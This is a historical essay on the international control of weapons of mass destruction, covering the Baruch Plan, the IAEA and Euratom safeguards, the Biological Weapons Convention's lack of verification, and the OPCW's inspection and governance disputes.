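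The report went to the Security Council, where the two sides seemed closer to agreement than they were. On 14 February 1947 Gromyko agreed that violators of the control system must not go unpunished, and Zuleta Angel quoted the remark back to him 11 days later. Australia's delegate thought some of the Soviet amendments had merit. In March the Council returned the matter to the Commission, which considered 12 Soviet amendments and accepted none.

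The second report, in September 1947, filled in the details of the control system. Ten governments again voted in favour. Poland abstained, and this time the Soviet Union voted against. The Council, busy with Palestine and with India and Pakistan, did not take up the report. In the third report, of May 1948, the Commission admitted that it had reached an impasse and asked to suspend its work.

When the Council debated the reports that June, Gromyko described the American plan as an international trust that American monopolies would run as they saw fit. The Soviet Union then vetoed a resolution approving all three reports. The dispute moved to the General Assembly, where there is no veto. In the autumn the Soviet delegation stopped insisting that prohibition come before control and offered to introduce both at the same time. The Assembly instead approved the majority's plan in a nonbinding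 resolution, by 40 votes to 6 with 4 abstentions.

The Assembly had also told the Commission to continue its talks, but they soon deteriorated. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and in November the Assembly agreed to suspend the Commission's work. In January 1952 it dissolved the Commission and gave the subject to a new Disarmament Commission.

### Why no agreement was possible

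The simplest explanation is that Stalin wanted a bomb. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, he was fully committed to building one from August 1945 and opposed any foreign inspectors on Soviet soil. Gromyko, who was there, said he was certain that Stalin would not have given it up, though he was recalling this forty years later. The University of Maryland's archive collection, *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, supports a slightly weaker claim, that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the negotiations closely but did not necessarily believe that an agreement was possible or even desirable. In a cable of November 1946, Molotov suggested adding a control body, created through the Security Council, to the Soviet proposal on arms reduction. This shows that they were willing to adjust their public position, but not that they would have let inspectors in.

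American officials had their own reasons to keep the bomb. The United States was sending its army home, and many officials saw atomic weapons as the only way to deter a Soviet attack on Europe. Bechhoefer believed that by January 1947 demobilization had gone so far that Soviet acceptance of the plan would have left the United States "naked". Officials also expected their monopoly to last for years, so they had little reason to trade it away quickly. Wu reports American estimates that the Soviet Union would need between five and 25 years to build a bomb, but it tested one three years after Baruch's speech.

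The plan's stages turned this reluctance into a specific grievance. Wallace said that the Soviet Union had two cards to play: American ignorance of its uranium deposits and of its scientific progress. Baruch's plan would have made it reveal both early, while the United States kept its bombs and decided later whether to continue. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto" because the United States could have abandoned the process halfway, having learned where the Soviet mines were and given up very little.

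The resolution of January 1946 did not specify who would decide when a stage was complete. In its first report, and again word for word in its third, the Commission proposed to make that decision itself. From Moscow's point of view this made the problem worse, because 10 of the Commission's 12 members had voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union would have had to trust that majority to tell the United States when to give up its bombs.

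Muddled American policymaking did less to prevent an agreement than Stalin's refusal to admit inspectors and the American government's refusal to disarm first. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, a war plan of January 1946 assumed 196 American bombs when there were about seven, and not even Truman had a clear idea of the number. Baruch changed the consultants' plan partly out of vanity, and he had told the public so often that the veto question was vital that he could hardly compromise on it. But a better-informed American team would still have faced both refusals. Zaidi and Dafoe also think that clearer policymaking would probably not have produced an agreement.

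They judge that failure was "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. If so, the veto dispute probably did not decide the outcome. If Baruch had dropped his demand in July 1946, the two governments would still have disagreed about inspectors and when the Americans would disarm.

Zaidi and Dafoe studied the episode for lessons about powerful new technologies, including AI. They find it striking that such a radical scheme became official American policy, and attribute this to the shock of the bomb and the war. They also find that plans of this kind may need the backing of hard-headed people who care mainly about national power. Baruch was such a person, but he and his team supported international control only while it required no substantial American compromise. Zaidi and Dafoe also list ways in which atomic energy is a poor guide to AI. Governments controlled atomic energy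 in the 1940s, whereas private companies lead in AI, and outsiders can detect a nuclear test more easily than progress in AI. People in 1946 had also seen what the bomb did to two cities.

They also warn that this is a single case, in which one large shock could have changed the result, and that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than American ones. The changes they think might have made agreement possible are all drastic, such as Stalin's death in the autumn of 1945, an equal balance of nuclear and conventional forces, and much less rivalry over Europe and Asia.

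## 1953–1972: the International Atomic Energy Agency and Euratom

On 8 December 1953, nearly two years after the UN General Assembly dissolved its Atomic Energy Commission, President Eisenhower asked the Assembly to support a new atomic agency. Governments would give it natural uranium and fissile material (which can sustain a chain reaction) from their stockpiles. The agency would store and guard the material like a bank and supply it for peaceful uses, above all electricity. According to Fischer, a former senior official of the agency who wrote its history, Eisenhower did not want his proposal to fail as Baruch's plan had. Eisenhower told the Assembly that his scheme could begin without the suspicion that any attempt at worldwide inspection would arouse.

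Eisenhower still hoped the bank would shrink the arsenals. Material given to it could not be used in weapons, and he hoped that in time neither superpower would have enough left for a knock-out blow. But contributions were voluntary. The United States pledged 5,000 kg of uranium-235 and offered to match what others gave, while the Soviet Union pledged 50 kg and the United Kingdom 20 kg. The American arsenal grew from 1,200 warheads in 1952 to 18,700 in 1960, and the Soviet arsenal grew from 50 to 1,700. Fischer calls the bank a "technical fix" that could not work until both governments had decided to disarm.

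American diplomats had already scaled back their aim. *Atoms for Peace* (Bechhoefer and Stein, 1957) cites a May 1954 note in which the United States told the Soviet foreign minister, Molotov, that the proposal was not meant to control atomic weapons. Molotov wanted a ban on the weapons first and objected that the scheme would spread bomb material around the world. Gerard Smith, an American official, later recalled telling his Secretary of State that Molotov understood the technology better than the Secretary did. When the Soviet side asked how the Americans would stop the spread, the American side could answer only that "ways could be found".

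In November 1954, with the Soviet Union still refusing to take part, the American ambassador suggested to the UN General Assembly that the agency might match requests with suppliers instead of holding nuclear material itself. The Soviet Union joined the talks in July 1955, and the negotiators restored the agency's role as a bank for nuclear material to the draft.

By 1956 officials at the US Atomic Energy Commission saw that promoting atomic energy worked against controlling it, because a country with a power reactor also had a source of plutonium. One of them, John Hall, asked whether the United States should drop the policy but decided against it, partly because other suppliers would sell reactors with fewer conditions. Combining promotion and control in one agency gave countries a reason to accept inspectors, since they would get fuel and equipment in return.

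### The Statute

In October 1956, 81 governments approved the agency's founding treaty, the IAEA Statute, which took effect in July 1957. Article II directs the agency to promote the peaceful use of atomic energy around the world and to ensure, "so far as it is able", that nobody uses its assistance for a military purpose. The second duty covers only assistance that the agency gives or supervises.

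According to Fischer, the only legal obligation of membership in the agency was to pay a share of its costs. A state accepted safeguards, the agency's system of accounting and inspection, if it received an agency project or asked for them.

Once a state had agreed, Article XII.A allowed the agency to examine and approve reactor designs, demand operating records, and send inspectors with access "at all times to all places and data" and to anyone who worked with the material. Bechhoefer and Stein, who had both advised the American negotiators, called these inspection powers unprecedented and were surprised by how little controversy they caused.

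India led the opposition to other parts of the safeguards, objecting to accounts of ordinary uranium and to the agency's right to dispose of the plutonium that power reactors produce. Under the compromise, states could keep as much plutonium as they could use for research or in reactors that existed or were under construction, and the agency could require them to deposit the rest. Article IX also requires the agency to spread its stores of fissile material among regions, much as the American consultants had wanted in 1946, and Article VII allows for guards. In *Looking back* (1987), Fischer describes the clauses on stores and guards as long forgotten.

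Article XII.C sets out what happens when a state breaks the rules:

- Inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board of Governors.
- If the Board finds that non-compliance has occurred, it must call on the state to correct it at once.
- The Board must also report it to all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly.
- If the state does not fully correct the breach within a reasonable time, the Board may cut off assistance and call for the return of materials and equipment.
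- The General Conference of all members may suspend a persistent violator's membership rights, on the Board's recommendation and by a two-thirds majority of those voting.

This settled who would decide whether a state had complied, which Baruch and Gromyko had both left open. Bechhoefer and Stein also thought that an accused state could not delay the penalties by starting a legal dispute over the Statute. But they pointed out that recovering misused material would depend on the cooperation of the state that had misused it.

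Losing assistance is a serious penalty only for a state that depends on the agency for fuel or equipment. The drafters expected states to depend on it because they thought uranium was scarce and the agency would distribute it. By 1957, as Fischer recalls, there was a glut of nuclear material. Members of the US Congress also preferred to supply countries directly so that they could choose the recipients. The United States had made nuclear cooperation agreements with 42 countries by the end of 1959, and the Soviet Union had 26 by 1968. The agency never became an important supplier, so its main penalty had little force.

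Any harsher measure had to come from the Security Council. Article III.B.4 requires the agency to notify the Council when its work raises questions within the Council's competence. The Soviet Union proposed this provision, and Fischer notes that it allowed Moscow to use its veto if Soviet interests were at stake, which Baruch had tried to prevent.

### The Board of Governors

The Board runs the agency between the annual meetings of the General Conference, and the Director General works under its authority. The Board's membership was the hardest question in the negotiations before the 1956 conference. The negotiators considered giving more votes to bigger contributors and permanent seats to the leading atomic powers, but rejected both ideas as impractical. They settled on 23 seats. The outgoing Board would choose 13 members, mainly for their technology or uranium, and the General Conference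 would elect ten. Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia and Syria proposed an amendment to increase the representation of Africa and the Middle East, but it failed on a 26–26 tie.

The Board now has 35 members. The outgoing Board designates the ten countries most advanced in atomic technology. If any of eight regions has no country among the ten, the Board also designates the most advanced country in that region. The Conference fills the other 22 seats by region, for two-year terms. In practice the United States, Russia and the other leading nuclear countries always have a seat, while most members take turns.

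No member of the Board has a veto. Except on budgets and a few other questions, the Board decides by a majority of those present and voting, so if all 35 members vote, 18 can find a state in non-compliance. Article VI does not bar a member from voting on its own case. A permanent member of the Security Council can be outvoted on the Board but can still veto sanctions in the Council.

### From single reactors to whole countries

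In its first years the Board could agree on little. In 1958 it met six or seven times, for a week each, and argued about which government should represent China and how often the Director General should report. The agency had not yet drawn up safeguards and had almost nothing to apply them to. It turned to technical assistance for developing countries and to the use of radioactive materials in science and medicine. It carried out its first safeguards inspection in 1962, at a Norwegian research reactor.

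American and Soviet views on safeguards began to converge in 1963. France had tested a bomb in 1960 and China followed in 1964, and neither superpower wanted many more countries to do the same. Their shared interest led to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). According to the IAEA's *Standard Text of an Agreement*, the treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and came into force on 5 March 1970.

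The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France and China, which had all exploded a nuclear device before 1967. They promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other countries make them. All other parties promise not to make or acquire them, and to accept IAEA safeguards. In return, Article IV recognises their right to peaceful atomic energy and promises them the fullest possible exchange of equipment and information. Under Article VI, every party undertakes to negotiate in good faith on nuclear disarmament.

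The Non-Proliferation Treaty required only states without nuclear weapons to admit inspectors. It created no body to judge whether the five nuclear-weapon states were negotiating disarmament in good faith, and it contains no penalties. A party can also leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

Each state without nuclear weapons had to negotiate its own safeguards agreement. A committee in Vienna finished a model text in March 1971, which the IAEA published as *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually known as INFCIRC/153. The model covers all nuclear material in all of a state's peaceful activities, whereas the older system allowed a country to have one reactor under safeguards and another outside them. An agreement based on the model lasts only as long as the state remains in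 the NPT.

Under the model, full safeguards begin only when material is pure enough to make into fuel or to enrich, so inspectors do not check mines and ore mills. The planners of 1946 had thought control of mines essential, and under the Acheson-Lilienthal plan the international authority would have taken control of them first. The Statute forbids the use of the agency's help for "any military purpose", but the model lets a state take material out of safeguards for a non-explosive military use, such as a submarine reactor, if it informs the agency and they agree on the reporting arrangements.

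### How routine inspections work

The state does most of the measuring. It divides its plants into accounting areas and reports what enters and leaves each one. Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of uranium, receives 200 kg and ships out 180 kg. It should have 520 kg. If a count finds 517 kg, the missing 3 kg is "material unaccounted for". It may be dust in the pipes, an error on the scales or theft. Inspectors take their own measurements, examine the records and judge whether normal error could explain the difference. They can also use seals and cameras to check that nobody has moved material between visits.

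The stated objective is to detect the diversion of significant quantities of material in time, and to deter it through the risk of early detection. The model provides for three kinds of inspection:

| Inspection | Purpose | Where inspectors may go | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ad hoc | Check the state's first report and later changes, or material crossing its borders | Before the routine points are agreed, anywhere the first report or related inspections indicate nuclear material; for transfers, the notified location | A week, or 24 hours for transfers |
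| Routine | Compare reports, records and material | Only agreed "strategic points", and the records | 24 hours where there is plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent, otherwise usually a week; some visits without notice |
| Special | Check a report of an unusual event or loss, or fill gaps in the state's information | Additional places, in agreement with the state | As soon as possible after consulting the state |

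The model also limits how much the agency may inspect. A reactor may receive at most one sixth of a person-year of routine inspection annually. For a large plant that handles plutonium, the limit is 30 × √E person-days a year, where E is the amount of material in "effective kilograms", a unit that gives more weight to material closer to weapons grade. A plant with 400 effective kilograms could therefore receive at most 600 person-days, or about two inspectors working full time. The 1946 estimate for one nationally run enrichment plant was 300 inspectors. The plants differ, and seals and instruments save labour, but the 1971 drafters were willing to accept much less inspection.

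The model safeguards agreement was written partly to protect industry. The agency may ask for only the minimum information it needs, must keep commercial secrets, and must not unduly interfere with a plant's operation. The state can reject individual inspectors, but the Board may consider repeated refusals that impede inspections.

### When the agency suspects something

The routine rules would not give an inspector access to Marovia's undeclared fourth plant, which is not on any list of strategic points. The agency would have to seek a special inspection, which it can do when it considers the information the state has provided, including its explanations, inadequate for the agency to do its job.

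The agency and the state must then consult at once, and the agency may obtain access to additional places "in agreement with the State". If Marovia refuses, it can ask the Board to consider the question and can take part in the Board's discussion. Either side can take an unresolved dispute to three arbitrators, whose decision binds both. If a visit is essential and urgent, the Board can call on Marovia to admit the inspectors before the arbitrators decide, but the inspectors still cannot enter if the police turn them away.

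Paragraph 19 of the model still gives the Board an important power. The Board can find that the agency is "not able to verify" that there has been no diversion, and report this to the Security Council, without proving that Marovia has diverted anything. A government that keeps inspectors out can therefore face a finding, and it cannot take that finding to arbitration. But the Board must consider how much assurance the existing inspections provide and give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it, and a government can use that opportunity to gain time.

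The wording also gives the Board a choice. Under Article XII.C of the Statute, it "shall" report non-compliance that it finds, but under paragraph 19 it "may" report that it cannot verify. Members who want to avoid a confrontation can argue that the evidence supports only the weaker conclusion and then vote to wait.

The model's guarantee covers all peaceful material, declared or not, so the agency had legal grounds to look for secret plants. But in practice, as the IAEA later acknowledged, it concentrated on declared material until the discovery of Iraq's secret programme led it to seek wider access in the 1990s.

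### Euratom

In 1957 Belgium, France, West Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands founded the European Atomic Energy Community, or Euratom, and gave it much stronger powers over companies than the IAEA had over anyone. Under Article 86 of the Euratom Treaty, the Community owns the plutonium, enriched uranium and other special fissile material in its members' civilian industries. This resembles the Acheson-Lilienthal plan only in law, because companies keep the right to use the material they have lawfully acquired, and they run their own plants.

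Euratom's inspectors have access at all times to the places, records and people they need to see. If a company refuses, the European Commission, which runs the system, can ask the president of the Community's Court of Justice for an order, and the president must decide within three days. If waiting would be dangerous, the Commission can issue the order itself and seek the court's approval afterwards. Marovia could spend months on consultations and arbitration over a similar IAEA request.

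Under Article 83 the Commission can punish a company directly. It can issue a warning, withdraw financial or technical help, place the company under outside administrators for up to four months, or take away some or all of its nuclear material. A company can challenge the penalty in court.

The Commission used this power in 1990 against Advanced Nuclear Fuels, which made reactor fuel at Lingen in West Germany. After a shipment of low-enriched uranium went to the United States by mistake, the Commission found that the company had broken the Community's safeguards rules and placed it under administration. The company sued, and in 1993 the Court of Justice ruled against it.

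This was real enforcement power, because the Commission did not need the company's consent. But the case is little evidence of how Euratom would deal with a hostile government. The company had made a mistake and had no weapons programme, and West Germany did not resist. Article 83 requires the Commission and the government concerned to agree on the administrators, so the Commission could not have taken this step against the government's wishes.

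Governments could accept these powers because the penalties fell on companies. The six had also shared an authority and a court for coal and steel since 1952, and they were building a common market. A government that defied the court over a fuel plant would have risked the benefits of this wider cooperation as well as its nuclear industry. The IAEA had members from both sides of the Cold War. It had no such court, and its members had no comparable shared benefits to lose.

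Euratom also required less of its member states, because its safeguards do not cover nuclear material meant for defence. For other material, it checks that companies use it for the purpose they have declared. France could therefore belong to Euratom while it built the bomb it tested in 1960. It might well have refused to sign a treaty that banned nuclear weapons.

Euratom's members were less willing to accept inspectors from outside. When they signed the NPT, they asked for an agreement that would leave the Community's rights and obligations unaffected, according to a preamble reproduced by Law Insider. The European Commission (1979) later described "lengthy and difficult discussions" with the IAEA over how to carry out the agreement. The resulting arrangement relied heavily on Euratom's own accounts and inspectors, and the IAEA checked their findings.

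### A weak version of the 1946 plan, or a useful start

Ozga (2001), in *The Principles of Nuclear Control*, compares the IAEA system with the principles that American planners developed in the 1940s. She argues that governments settled on international inspection of nationally run plants, an arrangement those planners had emphatically rejected. States compromised on one principle after another to protect their sovereignty and industries. They knew this would weaken the system, but thought an imperfect one was better than none. In her judgement, the system then failed in the ways the planners had predicted.

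The record supports most of this. Inspectors who saw only agreed points at declared sites could not provide the warning that the consultants had wanted. But governments probably would not have agreed to a stronger agency in 1956. According to Fischer, the Soviet Union proposed a system of reports and inspections in June 1947 that was similar to the NPT's, except that it would also have covered the United States and the Soviet Union. The Americans and their allies rejected it as inadequate. Twenty years later they accepted similar controls that applied only to countries without nuclear weapons.

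Fischer's account of the early years suggests, more favourably, that the agency could grow because it began with tasks governments would tolerate. When the United States and the Soviet Union began to cooperate in the 1960s, the agency already had staff in Vienna who could draw up a safeguards system, so the NPT's drafters did not have to create an inspectorate. By 1987 the agency had safeguards agreements with 96 states.

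The IAEA's promotional work helped secure funding for the growth of its safeguards. *Why Does the IAEA Do What It Does?* (Hibbs, 2017) describes a bargain in which richer countries got a larger safeguards budget and developing countries got more technical help. Between 1970 and 1994, the annual safeguards budget rose from $1.2 million to about $100 million, and the technical assistance fund rose from about $5 million to about $50 million. Some participants considered the deal cynical, but without it, poorer members would have had little reason to vote for more inspectors.

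The agency's founders also expected it to inspect nuclear plants for safety, but this role did not grow as safeguards did. Hibbs explains that no treaty obliged states to accept safety inspections, and the agency gave up the idea in the 1970s. Its Board has never agreed to make the safety standards binding. Safeguards grew because the NPT made what had been voluntary a legal duty for most countries, a change that required the support of both superpowers.

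The favourable verdict is convincing for verification, where the agency covered more countries, employed more inspectors and eventually gained more access, but it doesn't hold for enforcement power. The penalties in Article XII.C were designed for an agency that supplied scarce uranium, and neither the NPT nor INFCIRC/153 added new ones. A state that could build its own plants had little to fear from the Board except a referral to the Security Council.

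## From 1972: the bans on biological and chemical weapons

The UN General Assembly's first resolution, in 1946, called for the elimination of atomic weapons and other weapons of mass destruction, without listing the others. Two years later, according to a legal note by the United Nations (2021), a commission under the Security Council produced a list that covered lethal chemical and biological weapons as well as atomic explosives and radioactive material. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 already banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, but governments could still make and store them.

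For years diplomats tried to cover biological and chemical weapons in one treaty. In 1968 Britain proposed dealing with biological weapons first. Few generals valued them, because germs act slowly and can infect the attacker's own side, and President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969. Both superpowers' plans for a war in Europe included chemical weapons, so neither would give them up without inspection, which the Soviet Union resisted. Governments could ban biological weapons quickly because they left inspection out. They took another 20 years to agree on a chemical weapons treaty, but it gave inspectors one of the strongest rights of entry of any international body.

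### A ban with nobody to check it

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in 1975. Its members, now 189, promise never to make, store or acquire germs or toxins except in types and quantities that peaceful purposes justify. CBW Events' meeting report *The BWC Working Group* (2026) notes that this rule covers even pathogens that nobody has discovered yet. The rule's breadth also makes a breach hard to recognise, because identical tanks for growing anthrax can be lawful in a vaccine plant and unlawful in a weapons plant. Under the American plan of 1946, by contrast, a government that opened its own uranium mine would have broken the law whatever its reasons.

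The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention created no organisation. Under Article V, members commit to consult each other and cooperate in solving problems. Under Article VI, a member that finds another in breach may complain to the Security Council. The complaint must include "all possible evidence" (quoted in United Nations, 2004). All members must cooperate with any investigation the Council starts.

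Suppose a neighbour suspects that the fictional state of Marovia is making biological weapons in a vaccine plant. Under Article V, Marovia can consult with the neighbour for months without admitting inspectors. The neighbour can then go to the Security Council, but a permanent member allied with Marovia could veto an investigation, so Marovia might never have to refuse one.

Cuba tried consultation in 1997, when it accused an American aircraft of spreading a crop pest over the island. The members held a formal meeting, and several governments submitted their views. The chairman reported that no definite conclusion was possible because the subject was too technical and too much time had passed since the events.

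### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union, one of the three governments that kept the convention's official text, was expanding a secret weapons programme as the treaty came into force. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, nominally a civilian drug enterprise, which employed tens of thousands of people at its height.

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. The United States asked for an explanation under Article V of the Biological Weapons Convention and did not believe the answer, but it never lodged a complaint with the Security Council, where it would have faced a Soviet veto. The UN Charter's rule that a party to a dispute must abstain might have applied to a vote on an investigation, but permanent members had largely stopped observing that rule.

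A defector described the programme to British officials in 1989, and President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had continued long after the ban. The United States, Britain and Russia then agreed to visit one another's sites. The visits ended in the mid-1990s, before any foreign team had entered the Russian military laboratories.

An accident and defectors exposed the largest known breach of the convention, with little help from its procedures. Routine visits might not have caught it either, because some of the plants also made medicines. But inspectors in Sverdlovsk in 1979 could have tested the Soviet claim that tainted meat caused the anthrax outbreak, as a group of scientists did when Russia let them in in 1992.

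### Why the United States rejected inspections in 2001

In 1995 the convention's members began negotiating a protocol to add an inspectorate, through the BWC Ad Hoc Group. The group's drafts provided for a conference, an executive council and a technical staff. States would have declared their most relevant laboratories and plants, received visits, and faced investigations if another member suspected a breach. The conference could have suspended an offender's rights and recommended joint measures against it. Each state would also have had a right to protect commercial and national security information.

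In July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the group that his government could not support the protocol and that no redrafting would fix it. He argued that the inspections would not catch or deter cheating governments, because biological work is easy to hide, and that they would expose the secrets of American drug companies and of the military's defensive research. He also feared that the protocol would weaken controls on exports of dangerous equipment and germs.

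The same inspections could be both too weak and too intrusive, although critics thought it odd to make both complaints. A government can clean a secret laboratory in the days before a visit, while an honest company has to let strangers see its production methods. The objection about defensive research was also convenient for the American government, which had awkward projects of its own to explain. That September, *The New York Times* reported that American agencies had secretly built a small germ plant in Nevada and copied a Soviet bomblet. Officials said the work was defensive and therefore legal, but under the protocol other governments might have asked to judge this for themselves.

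Several other governments also had doubts about the text, so the United States may have spared them from voting against it. In December the United States proposed ending the group's mandate, and the members suspended their review conference for a year. The group never resumed its talks.

The members of the Biological Weapons Convention created a support unit in 2006 instead of an inspectorate. It had three staff, and in 2022 the members agreed to add a fourth. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, by comparison, has about 500. The support unit organises meetings and collects the annual declarations that states have agreed to make about their laboratories, though many states never send them.

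### Russia's complaint about Ukraine

After invading Ukraine in February 2022, Russia claimed that American-funded laboratories there were working on biological weapons. *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Confronting False Allegations and Disinformation* (Zanders, 2023) traces the claim to a disinformation campaign that was already about a decade old. Russia relied on documents that it said its forces had captured in Ukrainian laboratories. It requested a formal meeting of the convention's members, who could not agree on a conclusion, and then lodged the first complaint under Article VI.

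On 2 November 2022 the Security Council voted on a Russian draft that would have set up a commission of all 15 Council members to investigate. Russia and China voted in favour, the United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. The draft fell seven votes short of the nine it needed, and even with nine it would have failed because three permanent members opposed it.

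Few governments found the evidence convincing, so the vote does not show that the Council would turn down a well-founded complaint. But a permanent member would probably veto even a well-founded complaint against itself or a close ally. The lack of an inspectorate also hurt the accused. Ukraine and the United States could deny the claim, but they could not invite a standing body of inspectors whose report other governments would accept. *Armes biologiques* (La Nouvelle Tribune, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the Russian official Dmitri Medvedev repeated the accusation and extended it to more than 300 laboratories on three continents, again without supporting documents.

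### Five negotiating days left

The members returned to verification in 2022, when their review conference created a working group to study it along with six other subjects. The group decides by consensus, so any member can block its report. CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) records that the group missed its deadline in December 2025. The group added a session in February 2026.

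By then the delegates agreed that the 2027 review conference should create another group, open to all members, to discuss compliance and verification, but they disagreed about what it should cover. The United States proposed focusing verification on Articles I and II, which ban making or keeping the weapons and require members to destroy existing ones or divert them to peaceful uses. Others wanted verification to cover every article, including the promise of technical cooperation. Delegates also argued over whether to mention "legally-binding" measures, though some thought only such measures could work.

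Trade caused the hardest dispute. Importing countries want to challenge refusals to sell them equipment and materials, while exporters insist on deciding for themselves what to sell. Countries had accepted nuclear safeguards partly in exchange for access to technology, but governments have not settled the terms of such an exchange here.

CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that the chair, Frederico Meyer of Brazil, opened the August session by asking delegates to confirm text they had already accepted in informal talks. Someone objected to the first paragraph, and Meyer sent everyone home early to "think about if they want to be serious". Iran and Russia had raised objections throughout the previous sessions, and the United States opposed several passages that most others accepted.

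The pace then improved. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that by the end of the week delegates had agreed on 93.5 per cent of the text, at least provisionally. But every agreement on a paragraph lapses if the whole report fails. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who had presided over the 2022 conference, warned that failure would send the process back to 2021. UNODA's official meeting page, *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention*, lists the last session for 7–11 December 2026.

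If the delegates finish, the convention will gain a scientific advisory body, a system for matching offers of help with requests, and further talks on verification. None of these would give anyone the right to enter a laboratory. Meyer warned that a measure that only begins a new process in 2027 might not take effect until the 2032 review conference.

Kazakhstan (2024) has proposed a permanent international agency for biological safety. Even its draft would leave investigations to the Security Council and have the agency help carry them out.

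Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports, thinks critics of the convention overlook the fact that biological weapons have not spread as many people feared. He gives the convention much of the credit. He may be right that the ban made these weapons disreputable, but generals had doubts about them before 1972, so it is hard to know how many programmes the convention prevented.

### The chemical weapons inspectorate

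The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in April 1997. It bans making, storing and using chemical weapons, and requires members to destroy the weapons and production plants they have. Unlike the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it applies the same rules to every member, so all five permanent members of the Security Council have to admit its inspectors.

The treaty created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. All member states (193, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*) sit in a Conference that meets every year. They elect an Executive Council of 41 members for two-year terms, and a Director-General runs the inspectors and other staff. No state has a veto in the Conference or the Council. The Council decides matters of substance by a two-thirds majority of all its members, or 28 votes. The Conference tries to reach consensus and,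 if it can't, needs two-thirds of those voting.

Routine inspection starts with declarations, in which each state lists any chemical weapons it has and the industrial plants that handle certain chemicals. The treaty sorts these chemicals into three schedules. Schedule 1 contains nerve agents and other substances with almost no peaceful use, while Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry makes in large quantities, such as phosgene, which was used as a weapon in the First World War and is also used to make plastics.

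Inspectors then compare the declarations with what they find. They can send samples to outside laboratories, which must pass regular tests to keep their status, according to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025). The checks are much closer at weapons sites, where there are instruments on the premises and inspectors watch the destruction. In its first 17 years, the organisation carried out more than 5,000 inspections in 86 countries.

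| Power | Biological Weapons Convention | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Setting binding rules | Members agree on further understandings by consensus | Members can update the lists of chemicals without a new ratification by each state |
| Obtaining information | Annual declarations, which many states do not send | Compulsory declarations of weapons and relevant industrial plants |
| Entering sites | No right of entry | Routine inspections of declared sites; challenge inspections of any site |
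| Making a compliance finding | No body has this task; a member may complain to the Security Council | The Executive Council and the Conference, by two-thirds votes |
| Imposing a cost | Only the Security Council, subject to the veto | The Conference can suspend a state's rights and recommend sanctions; only the Security Council can order them |

The treaties differ most on inspection. On punishment, both leave anything severe to the Security Council or to individual governments.

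### Thirty-one votes to stop an inspection

Routine inspectors go to declared plants, so they would miss Marovia's undeclared one. Another member would have to request a challenge inspection, which the Executive Council can stop only by a three-quarters vote of all its members within 12 hours. IDSA notes that the Council's deliberations are not allowed to delay the inspection team.

To stop an inspection, the accused state needs the votes of three-quarters of the Council's 41 members, which rounds up to 31. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote, so if both sit on the Council, the accused needs 31 of the other 39 members. Under the Council's usual rule, an inspection would need 28 votes in favour, and 14 members could block it by abstaining.

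The accused state can still delay the inspectors. After landing, they may wait up to 36 hours to reach the edge of the site and up to 108 hours to get inside. Counting the minimum 12 hours' notice, the state could have about five days to prepare. While they wait, the inspectors can watch the exits and record the traffic. Once inside, they have up to 84 hours. The state may cover equipment and papers that have nothing to do with chemical weapons, but it must then find another way to settle the inspectors' doubts.

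Five days could be long enough to remove much of the evidence from a biological laboratory. A chemical plant is harder to clean, because traces of nerve agents and their breakdown products can remain in pipes, concrete and soil.

No state has ever requested a challenge inspection, although Cuba has accused the United States of breaching the convention at Guantánamo Bay, and the United States has publicly accused several other members. One difficulty is that the accuser has to say where to look and why, which may reveal a spy or what its satellites can see. Another is that if the inspectors find nothing in 84 hours, a guilty government can present the visit as proof of innocence.

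Governments also worry about retaliation, since an accused government can demand an inspection of one of the accuser's own military sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention also offers gentler steps. A member can ask the Council to obtain an explanation and, if the member still has doubts after 60 days, request a special session of the Conference. Each year without a challenge inspection probably makes the first request look more hostile, so governments that might have treated a request as an ordinary check now avoid making one.

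The threat of inspection may deter some cheating, but no one can measure this, and deterrence depends on governments believing that someone would eventually request an inspection. Syria is the hardest case for this argument, because many governments were convinced that it had kept chemical weapons, yet none requested a challenge inspection.

### The dismissal of José Bustani

The OPCW's structure protects it from a veto, but it depends on its members for money. José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, became its first Director-General in 1997, and the members unanimously gave him a second term in 2000. Early in 2002 the United States, which paid about 22 per cent of the budget, demanded that he resign.

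American officials accused Bustani of mismanaging the organisation and of acting without consulting its members. He believed their real objection was to his effort to bring Iraq into the convention, which would have sent his inspectors to Baghdad while the United States was building a case for war. The OPCW did have money troubles and had cut back its inspections, but this was partly because members, including the United States, had paid late.

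In March an American motion of no confidence won only 17 of the 28 votes it needed in the Executive Council, with 5 against and 18 abstentions. The United States then called a special session of the Conference, where abstentions do not count. By several accounts, it let other members know that it might stop paying if Bustani stayed. On 22 April the Conference dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions, which means that about a third of the membership voted to remove him.

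In 2003 the International Labour Organization's tribunal, which hears staff cases from many international bodies, ruled the dismissal unlawful and awarded Bustani compensation. It reasoned that the head of such an organisation cannot be independent if members may remove him whenever they like. By then his successor was in place.

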